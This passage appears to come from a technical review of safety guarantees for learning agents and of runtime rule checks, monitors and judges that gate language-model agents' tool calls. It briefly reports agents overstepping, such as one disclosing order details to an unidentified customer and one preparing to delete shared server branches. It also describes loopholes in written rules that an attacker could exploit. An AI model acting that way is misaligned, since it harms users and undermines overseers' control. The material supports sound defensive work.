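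For example, a motor controller might need 4 milliseconds in every 20, a safety check 15 in every 50, and a route planner 15 in every 100. Together they use 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.65 of the processor's time, so they pass the test. But if the check once needs 45 milliseconds instead of 15, it misses its own deadline, and the route planner can't run until the check finishes.

The operating system can protect the planner by giving the check a time budget and pausing it when the budget runs out. The check's result still comes late, so de Niza and colleagues add the small verified routine that makes their drone hover. The paused check may later produce a command based on an old position, so designers need a rule for whether to use or discard it. De Niza and colleagues leave that rule to each application.

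If the check has a time limit and a fallback, engineers can calculate the car's top speed without knowing how long the check might run. The delay t in the stopping formula becomes the time limit plus the worst-case times for the sensors, the fallback routine and the brakes. A check that often exceeds its limit causes unnecessary stops, but not collisions. A longer limit would prevent some of these stops, but the car would have to drive more slowly all the time.

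Clock errors can also break a guarantee. Malik simulated two robots that had to stay at least 1 metre apart as their paths crossed. One filter required a distance that shrank over time, as measured by the robot's own clock. When the clock jumped back by 0.9 seconds, as can happen when a computer corrects its time over a network, the required distance grew. No command could then satisfy the filter, and the robots collided. Malik's clock-free alternative adds 0.7 metres to the minimum, the distance that two robots moving at 1 m/s each could close in 0.35 seconds, so they always keep 1.7 metres apart.

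## What can be guaranteed while an agent is still learning

Engineers compute shields and safety filters from a model of the machine and its surroundings. An agent that learns by trial and error often starts without such a model and can gather the missing information only by acting. Some of its actions may do harm, so a guarantee that covers the learning period must be based on something known before the first action.

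### The two-worlds argument

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a frozen pond. Crossing the ice would save ten minutes on every trip. The ice might hold, or it might break and sink the robot, and the robot's observations from the bank would be the same either way.

Let p be the probability that the robot ever steps onto the ice. Its observations before that step are the same whether the ice is thin or thick, so p is the same too. The robot sinks with probability p if the ice is thin, and never uses the shortcut with probability 1 − p if the ice is thick. A robot that keeps its risk of sinking below 1% therefore has a more than 99% chance of never using the shortcut when the ice is thick. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the robot can't learn which kind of ice it is until it steps on it.

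Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Liaw and Plaut prove a version for repeated choices in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025). In each of T rounds, the agent either abstains, which earns 0, or acts. Acting earns 1 per round in the good world and 1 − LT in the bad one, where L is a positive constant. If both worlds are equally likely, an agent that ever acts loses at least (LT − 1)/2 on average, compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. An agent that never acts loses T/2. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the losses are 499.5 and 500. Both grow linearly with T, so a longer task doesn't bring the agent closer to the best behaviour.

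Most results in learning theory depend on the assumption that the agent can recover from every error, for example because someone resets it after each episode. That assumption is reasonable for a computer game but not for a robot that could fall into a pond and be destroyed.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies what happens without this assumption. Its theorem concerns agents that eventually act optimally in every environment with computable probabilities. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so any given event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the agent can't keep earning nearly the maximum reward forever. It doesn't apply to agents whose designers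 use prior knowledge to rule out some environments in advance.

### What can serve as prior knowledge

The robot could start with any of the following:

- A safe policy, such as the path around the pond.
- A safety model, such as a table of the weight that ice of a given thickness can carry.
- Smoothness, meaning that similar situations have similar outcomes. If the ice carries the robot easily at one point, it will also hold a few centimetres further on.
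- Earlier data, such as records of other robots' crossings.

In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) give an example of a safety model for a car that is learning to drive and is approaching a stop sign. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it could still stop in time after accelerating until its next decision, as with the Simplex switch. It can learn the rest of its driving by trial and error.

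When rewards change smoothly from one situation to another, an agent can extend what it knows a little at a time. If acting earns 0.5 in a familiar situation, and the reward falls by at most 0.1 per unit of distance from it, acting can't do harm within 5 units. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only in a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting wherever the evidence shows harm. Its total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but it allows some mistakes, and the bound on the loss gets exponentially worse with the number of features that describe a situation.

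Safe policy improvement uses earlier data to check a new policy. As Delgrange (2026) explains in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, the method keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts the new policy only if it improves on the old one in all of them. It needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to general environments.

An agent without such knowledge can sometimes ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in the worst case an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe unless it asks its mentor constantly. Less help is needed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and if advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. Under those conditions, the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's and the share of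 steps on which it asks for help both approach zero as the task gets longer.

### Three promises about safety

Papers on safe learning make promises that sound alike but differ in what they allow:

- No violation at any step, including during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives planetary exploration and healthcare as applications that call for this.
- Violations below a limit on average. The agent pays a cost for each unsafe step, and its expected total cost per episode must stay under the limit.
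- A safe policy once training ends. The agent may do any amount of damage before then, so this suits training in a simulator.

Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1 for every step on thin ice. Two policies can have the same average penalty but behave very differently.

| Policy | Episodes with a violation | Unsafe steps in each of those episodes | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 | 1 |
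| B | 1% | 100 | 1 |

Both policies meet a limit of 1 on the average cost, but policy A breaks the rule in every episode. Lowering the limit to 0.01 ensures that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation, but it also rules out policy B, which already meets a 1% limit on the probability of a violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a stricter alternative, in which the total cost must stay under the limit with probability 1.

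The term "zero violation" can also mislead. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use it for an algorithm whose expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. Because this guarantee covers only the average cost, the actual cost in a single episode can still exceed the limit.

### How many samples a guarantee takes

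An agent that estimates its own model has to know how wrong the estimates may be. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple answer. To estimate one probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, it is enough to take

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent samples. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. A margin of 0.05 then takes about 740 samples, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400. A margin five times as narrow always takes 25 times as many samples.

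If a model contains 10,000 estimated probabilities and each has a 5% chance of being outside its margin, about 500 could be wrong, and any one of those could make the shield allow a dangerous action. The usual remedy is to divide the total allowed chance of error, δ, among the estimates. If δ is 0.05, each estimate is allowed a 0.000005 chance of error.

| Margin | Samples for one probability | Samples for each of 10,000 probabilities | Samples in total |
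|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 740 | 2,600 | 26 million |
| 0.01 | 18,400 | 64,500 | 645 million |

The stricter confidence multiplies the samples needed per probability by only 3.5, because δ appears inside a logarithm. The number of probabilities matters much more. If the 10,000 probabilities belong to different state-action pairs, a robot that takes a step every 50 milliseconds needs 15 days to collect the samples for the wider margin and more than a year for the narrower one. Both times assume that it visits all the pairs equally often, and they would be longer otherwise.

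Hoeffding's bound is loose when harm is rare. If an action causes no harm in 740 trials, the bound only shows that the risk is below 5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the counts, puts it below 0.5% at the same confidence level.

### Shields learned from data

The budget shield described earlier gives the agent a risk budget to divide among the possible next states, but it needs the true transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapt it to estimated ones:

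1. Try every action in every state many times in a simulator, and count the outcomes.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition probability, so that all the intervals are correct together with 95% confidence.
3. For each state, calculate the lowest risk the agent can achieve if the environment always picks the worst probabilities within the intervals.
4. While the agent runs, allow an action only if the budgets for the next states average no more than the current budget under those worst probabilities.

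The proof is short once the known-model case is settled. If the intervals are correct, the true environment is one of those the shield guards against, so a policy that is safe in the worst of them is safe in the true one. The guarantee covers both training under the shield and later use. With a 5% limit on harm, an episode has at most a 5% risk if the intervals are correct, but there is a separate chance of up to 5% that they aren't. If they are wrong, the limit may fail in every episode, because all episodes use the same intervals.

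A shield built on point estimates treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Suppose an action does harm 8% of the time and the limit is 5%. In 20 trials, there is a 52% chance of observing at most one harmful outcome, in which case the shield allows the action. A robust shield blocks the action even after only one harmful outcome in 20 trials, because the Clopper–Pearson interval then extends to 25%. A learning agent makes the problem worse because it looks for high-reward actions, which may include dangerous ones that a shield using point estimates allows by mistake.

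Robust shields also block safe actions. An action that never does harm must be tried 72 times before the interval for its probability of harm falls below 5%, and 368 times before it falls below 1%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the approaches in six simulated environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair.

| Shield | Few samples | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
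| Point estimates | Often misses the safety threshold, despite high reward | Approaches the shield with the true model |
| Robust | Safe but with low reward, or impossible to construct | Safe, with reward close to that of the shield with the true model |

The observed safety rates come from three training runs, with 15 test episodes per evaluation. An agent that fails 10% of episodes would still pass all 15 about one time in five, so the proof is better evidence of safety than these tests are.

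Collecting the data is a large part of the work. The shield for Pac-Man ignores the coins, which don't affect safety, so it needs only 4,624 states. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, it still needs about 92 million samples for each available action. The samples come from a simulator that can start in any state, so the method doesn't keep a real robot safe during data collection.

The intervals also can't prove that an outcome is impossible, because harm may still have a tiny probability after any number of harmless trials. The method therefore has to be given in advance either the outcomes each action can have or the smallest probability that any possible outcome can have.

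### Shields that loosen as the model improves

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has no such simulator and must learn in the environment itself. It knows which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. The shield starts with almost no data. After every 1,000 training episodes, the algorithm updates its estimates and computes a new shield.

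The shield allows an action if the estimated probability that the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps is at least 95%. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows any action whose estimated probability is within one percentage point of the highest. At the start, nearly every action seems unsafe, so this fallback applies most of the time.

In this design, when the shield blocks an action for lack of data, the agent can't collect the data that would unblock it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores at random, which it does on 5% of steps, or about five times in a 100-step episode. When they applied the shield to these steps as well, the agent tended to settle for the first acceptable route, and in two of the five environments it missed better ones.

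The results in an environment called gravity show how much reward the agent loses by being cautious. The agent earns reward by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in.

| Agent in the gravity environment | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield with learned probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

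Keeping the agent safe lowers its reward by about 10 points, even when it knows the true probabilities. Having to learn them lowers the reward by nearly 12 more points, with almost no gain in safety.

How far ahead the shield looks also affects safety and reward. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. When the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

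These shields don't give a firm guarantee. In an aircraft simulation, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5%. The shield doesn't account for the risk the agent has already taken, the fallback allows actions above the threshold, and the default method for estimating the intervals has no proven confidence level. Caution about unfamiliar actions can also increase the risk. In the simulation, the agent found an imperfect route early, and the shield then kept it there because the alternatives had less data and so seemed more dangerous.

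### Safe optimisation with Gaussian processes

A continuous setting, such as the strength of a robot's steering correction, has infinitely many possible values, so they can't all be tested. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that assumes nearby values give similar results. It predicts the result for each untested value, with a margin of error that grows with the distance from tested values.

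Safe optimisation starts from a setting that engineers know to be safe. The algorithm tests another setting only if the pessimistic end of that setting's predicted range meets the safety limit. Each test narrows the predicted ranges of nearby settings, which usually makes more settings available. If the smoothness assumptions hold, every tested setting is safe with high probability.

For example, suppose a robot's wobble must not exceed 10 degrees and changes by at most 3 degrees per unit of steering strength. If the robot wobbles by 4 degrees at strength 1, every strength up to 3 is safe. If a test at strength 3 gives 7 degrees, every strength up to 4 is safe. But if the robot wobbles too much between strengths 5 and 6, the algorithm never reaches strength 7, even if that is the best setting. As in the two-worlds argument, it would have to jump over the dangerous stretch without evidence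 of what lies beyond it.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to a 2015 paper by Sui and colleagues. Their approach has succeeded on real machines, but it typically tunes only a few parameters and ignores how one action affects the next. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to agents that act over many steps. Their method guarantees safety by proving stability, but someone must reset the machine after every step, and the method divides the continuous states into a grid to compute the set of safe states.

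### Falling back on a safe policy

The method of Wendl and colleagues, called SOOPER, avoids the grid by starting from a whole policy that is safe but performs poorly. Engineers can train one in a simulator or on old data. At every step, the agent may follow its new policy only if

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the future cost < d,

where d is the limit on the cost of an episode. The future cost is what the safe policy would incur if it took over after the proposed action. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. The full formula also gives later costs less weight.

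Suppose the limit d on total cost is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 4. If the safe policy would incur at most 5 more after the proposed action, the agent may take that action. If the safe policy might incur 7 more, it takes over immediately. This resembles a Simplex switch, except that the agent learns the estimate of whether the backup can still keep the total within the limit.

The agent improves its policy in simulated episodes on the learned model. An episode ends when the safe policy would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover when it can earn more by itself. It also earns a bonus for exploring where the model is uncertain, and this exploration makes the estimates less pessimistic and gives the agent more freedom.

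Under the paper's assumptions, with high probability the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode, and the average reward approaches that of the best safe policy. The main assumptions are that the starting policy is safe, the environment is smooth, and the true environment lies within the model's margins of error. The practical version estimates these margins from the disagreement among several neural networks, and no proof exists for this method.

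Wendl and colleagues trained a small remote-controlled race car this way on the real track. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It made 60 decisions per second, so each one could take at most 17 milliseconds. Over five training runs, the car stayed within its average cost limit throughout and ended with about twice the reward of the starting policy.

### The effect on learning speed

A known safe policy makes learning safer but usually slower. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues follows the safe policy until it has enough data, then picks the most promising policy whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. Compared with similar algorithms that may exceed the limit during training, its bound on lost reward is larger by a factor of

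H / (τ − c),

where H is the number of steps per episode, τ the cost limit and c the safe policy's cost. With 100 steps, a limit of 10 and a safe policy that costs 5, the factor is 20. If the safe policy costs 9, the factor is 100, because the agent has less room to experiment.

The bound on the average loss per episode shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so a bound 20 times as large takes 400 times as many episodes to reach the same level. These are worst-case bounds, so the delay in practice may be much smaller. If the agent knows that a safe policy with a certain cost exists but doesn't know the policy itself, a second algorithm keeps the total violation below a fixed amount however long training lasts.

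Mestres and colleagues prove a bound for agents that adjust a policy directly, without learning a model. With high probability, the safety violation during training stays below a margin that depends partly on the number of episodes the agent runs before each update. Halving the sampling error ε takes four times as many episodes, and the number required also grows with the number of parameters in the policy. Under the bound, a neural network with 100,000 parameters would need about 1.8 billion episodes per update, assuming 1,000 updates, ε = 0.05, 95% confidence overall and gradient estimates of at most 1 per parameter. They successfully transferred policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that these tests did not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

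A shield can also speed up learning, as it did in most of the 2017 experiments with known models. One reason is that crashes cut episodes short. If an unshielded agent has a 5% chance of crashing at each step, an episode of up to 100 steps lasts 20 steps on average. A shield that prevents the crashes gives the agent five times as much experience per episode, and more of it comes from the later parts of the task.

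This advantage depends on the shield staying the same and leaving the useful actions available. In three of the environments used by Brorholt and colleagues, the reward dropped after shield updates, most of all after the first, because the agent had adapted to the old restrictions. The reward recovered as the agent learned the new ones. Fulton and colleagues found that penalising an agent for actions that the shield rejects lowered performance and did not teach the agent to avoid unsafe states.

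## Formal rule checks on the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent's actions are in one respect easier to check than motor commands, because each tool call specifies the tool and its arguments. Ordinary software can compare the call with a written rule without modeling a road or a machine. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a small language for writing such rules. Several other systems offer stronger checks, most of which take more computation.

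### One payment through a rule engine

An AgentSpec rule has three parts: an event that triggers it, conditions to test, and an enforcement action such as asking the user to confirm. A rule for the payments assistant in this style might look like this:

```
rule:     confirm_payment
trigger:  the assistant calls transfer(payee, account, amount)
check:    amount > 500, or account differs from the payee's saved account
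enforce:  ask the user
```

The second condition guards against forged invoices that carry a real supplier's name but a criminal's account number. Suppose the assistant reads such an invoice and proposes to transfer €80 to the plumber. The rule engine then does the following:

1. It parses the call into a tool name and three arguments. If the amount is missing or isn't a number, it blocks the call.
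2. It looks up the plumber's saved account number in the bank's list of payees. It can't rely on the assistant for this number, because the assistant has just read the forged invoice.
3. It evaluates the conditions. The amount is below €500, but the account numbers differ, so the rule applies.
4. It holds the transfer and shows the user the amount and both account numbers.

If neither condition had been true, the engine would have allowed the transfer immediately. A stricter rule could block the transfer and return an error message to the assistant.

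According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by household agents, and evaluating a rule took milliseconds.

### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules depend on the agent's earlier calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system for enforcing such rules. In one example, an online shop's agent may open an order only if it has successfully looked up a customer by email and that customer owns the order. Without this check, an agent in one test disclosed order details to a customer it had not identified.

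Agent-C keeps a record of every tool call, with its inputs, its output and the relevant state. It translates the rules and the record into logical formulas. When the model writes a tool call, a solver (a program that searches for a way to make a formula true) tests whether the record plus the new call could still continue into a run that obeys every rule. If it could, Agent-C sends the call. If not, the record plus the call is a bad prefix, in the terms of the theory of enforceable rules, and Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the model receives an error message.

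Agent-C releases a call only after the solver has confirmed that a compliant continuation exists, so every released call leaves the record compliant. In the experiments, the solver had two minutes per query, and a timeout counts as a refusal. The soundness proof assumes that no other program changes the state in the meantime. If someone edited the list of payees between the look-up and the transfer, the verdict could be out of date.

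Agent-C also accepts rules about the future, such as "after opening a file, close it", but its guarantee for them is weaker. During the run the agent could still close the file later, so the solver reports no violation. If the agent finishes without closing it, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error, and the theorem about complete runs covers only runs without this mark. A rule that a confirmation email must follow every payment would have the same weakness, because Agent-C would detect a missing email only after the payment had gone through.

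Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The first two columns of figures cover the 115 shop tasks, and the times are averages over both the shop and airline tasks.

| Guardrail | Runs that obeyed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |
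| DynaGuard, a language-model judge | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |

The theorem predicts the 100%, so the completion rate is the more informative result. That rate doubled, partly because Agent-C lets the model replace a forbidden call with a permitted one. However, AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks than Agent-C did, 38.7% against 35.8%. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones.

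Tasks took 44% longer with Agent-C and 23% longer, or 76 seconds, with AgentSpec. If a rule takes milliseconds to evaluate, rule evaluation can't account for those 76 seconds. Most of the increase probably comes from extra steps the checks cause, such as identifying customers and retrying blocked calls, which increase N in the formula N(a + c).

Rejected calls use fewer output tokens when the developer runs the model, because Agent-C can return to the start of the tool call and let the model continue from there. If the model runs on a company's servers, Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. With the smaller Qwen3-8B on the shop tasks, returning to the start of the call used 359 output tokens each time the agent ran the model, and resending the prompt used 600.

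### Predicting a violation

A household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A rule that triggers after ten minutes comes too late, because the robot still has to walk back. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates the risk earlier.

Engineers choose a few yes/no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, so five facts give up to 32 states. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. These probabilities already reflect how the agent tends to act, so the chain doesn't represent the choice of action separately, as an MDP does.

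The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i),

where n_i is the number of times the agent left state i, n_ij is how often it went to j, and k_i is the number of possible next states. Suppose the robot left a state 30 times, had three possible next states and never entered the dangerous one. The estimate for the dangerous state is 1/33, or 3%, so a short record can't make a possible accident look impossible.

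A program uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the model's input. A warning doesn't block any action, so in that mode ProbGuard is a monitor rather than a gate. Wang and colleagues compared the two responses on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

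| Response when the probability of staying safe falls below 90% | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the model | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

In a driving simulator, ProbGuard's longest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, with the threshold set at 70%. At that threshold, it also raised an alarm in every safe run. At 30% it raised no false alarms, but its average warning time ranged from 15.84 seconds in one scenario to 0.01 seconds in another.

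Each driving check took about 101 milliseconds, slightly longer than the car's 100-millisecond control cycle. Wang and colleagues suggest running the check once every ten cycles, which is once a second. Because the check gives a third of a second's warning, the car could easily collide between checks.

For the household agent, calculating the probability took 430 milliseconds per decision. Because the chain doesn't change during a run, ProbGuard can calculate the values for all states in advance and look them up. That reduced the delay to 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest models and to under 50 milliseconds for models with 32 states.

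The statistical guarantee is that the calculated probability is probably close to the true one. To be within 0.1 of it with 95% confidence, the driving models need 185 to 1,016 recorded runs, and the household models need 530 to about 100,000. Wang and colleagues used 30 per scenario, so their results don't have this guarantee. More runs wouldn't help if the chosen facts left out something important, such as whether there is water in the pot.

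### Policy code verified in advance

*VeriGuard* (Dantas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates a policy as program code and proves that the code meets its specification before the agent starts. The system then uses the code as a runtime check.

For the payments assistant, the policy could be a short function that takes a proposed transfer and the user's approvals and returns "allow" or "block". A proof could establish that it never returns "allow" for an unapproved transfer above €500. At runtime the assistant would wait only for the function to run, because the proof would already be complete. Dantas and colleagues do not report a measured delay for VeriGuard. They note that the policy must be finite and fixed in advance, so a new payment tool would need a new policy and a new proof.

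### When the facts are uncertain

The rule "don't email confidential files to outsiders" depends on a fact that software can only estimate. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on the risk that an agent will break such a rule.

In their example, an agent redacts the sensitive details in file A, merges the result with file B and emails it to a supplier. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, and file B has a 20% chance. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The email leaks information if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

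If the three facts are independent, the second kind of leak has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk is

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the facts may be connected. If the tool fails only on sensitive files, the probability of the second kind of leak rises to 0.1. If the two kinds of leak also never happen together, the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the highest that any connection between the facts can make it. A gate that blocks emails with a risk of 30% or more would block this one if it allowed for such connections, but would let it through if it assumed independence.

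The difference can be much larger. Suppose the agent runs the redaction tool twice on the same file. The chance that both runs fail is 1% if the failures are independent, but still 10% if the tool overlooks the same name each time.

Finding the worst case exactly requires a computer to consider every combination of facts, and 40 yes/no facts have more than a trillion combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues write the rules in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones, and break the derivation into steps with at most two inputs. They then track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. This turns the problem into a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that solvers can handle in polynomial time. The simplified problem allows every distribution that the exact one allows, so its answer may be higher than the true worst case but never lower.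 The gate may therefore block some actions that an exact calculation would allow.

On recorded command-line tasks with a risk limit of 20%, this method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit. A simulation that assumed independence blocked 60% of them. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the probabilities for the files and the redaction tool at random, so these tests measure how accurate the calculation is, not how many real leaks it would prevent. They also excluded command-line tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules because they couldn't compute the exact answer for those.

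The bound becomes less useful in long runs. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the bound on the chance that the result is sensitive is 100%, compared with 64% if the files were independent. The gate would then block any email containing the result. The method also needs a description of how each tool handles sensitive data, which nobody can prepare in advance for scripts that the agent writes itself. It also assumes that an attacker can't make the classifier or the redaction tool fail more often.

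### Why the check is usually cheap

The measured delays cover different amounts of work, so the table gives the unit for each.

| Check | Unit | Test setting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | One rule | Coding, household and driving agents | Milliseconds |
| Agent-C | Whole task | Customer service, Qwen3-32B | 480 s, against 333 s without a guardrail |
| ProbGuard | One decision | Simulated household | 430 ms, or under 50 ms with stored values |
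| ProbGuard | One check | Driving simulator | 101 ms |
| Datalog method (Solko-Breslin and colleagues) | One recorded run | Command-line tasks | 221 ms |
| Datalog method (Solko-Breslin and colleagues) | One recorded run | Tasks with various tools | 303 ms |
| Datalog method (Solko-Breslin and colleagues) | One analysis task | Leaks in cryptographic software | 1,927 ms |

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, measured how long a language model and a formal check each take. In their system, the model turns driving directions into a logical formula, and a verifier tests whether the formula complies with the safety rules. A round took 0.79 seconds on one graphics processor. Generation took 95.9% of this, preparing the formulas 1.2% and verification 2.9%, so a faster verifier could have saved at most 23 milliseconds.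 Because the system checks plans rather than tool calls, the exact percentages don't carry over to a payments gate.

With language-model agents too, generating an action takes far more computation than checking it against a rule. A language model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token, so a tool call of 50 tokens takes about 800 billion. Checking the plumber's payment against its rule takes one look-up and two comparisons.

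Checks that solve an optimisation problem or search for a proof at runtime can take much longer. The GPT-5.5 agent's step takes 3.75 seconds, so a 221-millisecond check adds 6%, while a 1,927-millisecond check adds 51%.

### What the guarantees cover

A gate that compares every call with the full history can make a rule hold throughout the run, as with the daily transfer cap, so Dantas and colleagues' conclusion that runtime checks cover only single steps or short stretches of a task needs some qualification. Such a gate still can't guarantee that the task as a whole turns out well. If the assistant pays the same €80 invoice twice, both transfers can comply with every rule about amounts and accounts, so preventing the second payment would require a separate rule against duplicates.

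Methods that verify a whole plan in advance could catch such errors, but the agent usually chooses each step only after it has the result of the last one. The verified systems in the review handle 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task can involve hundreds.

Dantas and colleagues also found the overheads hard to compare, because some are given per rule and others per request or per window of several actions. Of the six systems in their overhead table, they give a figure in milliseconds only for AgentSpec. They also state that no included study reports the effect on the time for a whole task. However, the papers on Agent-C and ProbGuard do give times, and the Agent-C paper compares whole tasks with and without the check, which is still rare.

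Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. One of these claims, that runtime rules can achieve 100% compliance in restricted settings, rests on two studies.

### Mistakes in the rule itself

A formal check enforces the rule as written, even if the rule doesn't express what its author meant. Suppose a user wants the assistant to "ask before paying anyone new", and a programmer writes a rule that looks for the payee's name in the address book. The rule engine would apply this rule correctly and still approve a forged invoice in the name of the user's plumber, because that name is in the address book.

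The Agent-C paper contains a similar gap. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formal condition accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without testing whether the card belongs to the customer. It would therefore accept a stranger's card, though the shop's refund software might reject it.

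Language models can translate plain-language requirements into formal ones, but the result can be grammatically correct and still have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark called Planetarium, in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model trained specially for the task reached 34.2%.

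These figures may not apply to current models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024, or to safety rules, because a payment rule can be one line while a PDDL problem has to describe a complete starting situation and goal. Li and colleagues report 93.6% accuracy for their final model on 300 navigation instructions of their own. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules for the shop, and an agent using them obeyed the policy and completed tasks exactly as often as with handwritten rules. But they tested these rules only with ordinary customers, and a missing condition would show up only if somebody tried to exploit it.

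Some translation tools prompt the user to clarify ambiguous wording or split a long requirement into parts. According to Dantas and colleagues, both methods reduce errors but do not eliminate them. Whoever writes a rule can also test it on calls it should allow and calls it should block, such as a refund to a stranger's gift card.

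## Classifiers and language models as judges of actions

Fixed rules can't reliably enforce "never send private information to strangers", because no list of patterns covers everything that is private. A search for long strings of digits would find a card number in an email, but it would also flag a parcel's tracking number and miss "Anna can't come on Tuesday because of the chemotherapy". Such cases need a judge, a machine-learning model that estimates whether an action breaks a rule. Because judges make mistakes, a gate that relies on one can have a statistical guarantee at best.

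Other rules depend on what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent prepared a command to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Whether an action is harmful can also depend on the state of the computer. In an example from *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a user asks an agent to clear the YouTube entries from the browser history. Deleting the whole history would remove every other entry too. The same action would be harmless if the history contained only YouTube pages.

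### Kinds of judge

The simplest judges are small classifiers. Developers fine-tune a small language model on labelled examples until it gives reliable verdicts, often as a single token. The classifier in *Persona Guardrail* outputs only "allow" or "block". It reads at most 4,096 tokens, and the system rejects longer requests, 2.1% of the total, without running the model.

A probe takes even less computation because it applies a small formula or neural network to internal values that the agent's own model already computed while reading the text. Only someone with access to those values can use a probe.

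A prompted language model receives the rule, the proposed action and some context, and writes a verdict. Developers can change the rule by editing the prompt, whereas a classifier may need new examples and more training. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that reasons from a written policy. Reasoning can also take a lot of time and computation.

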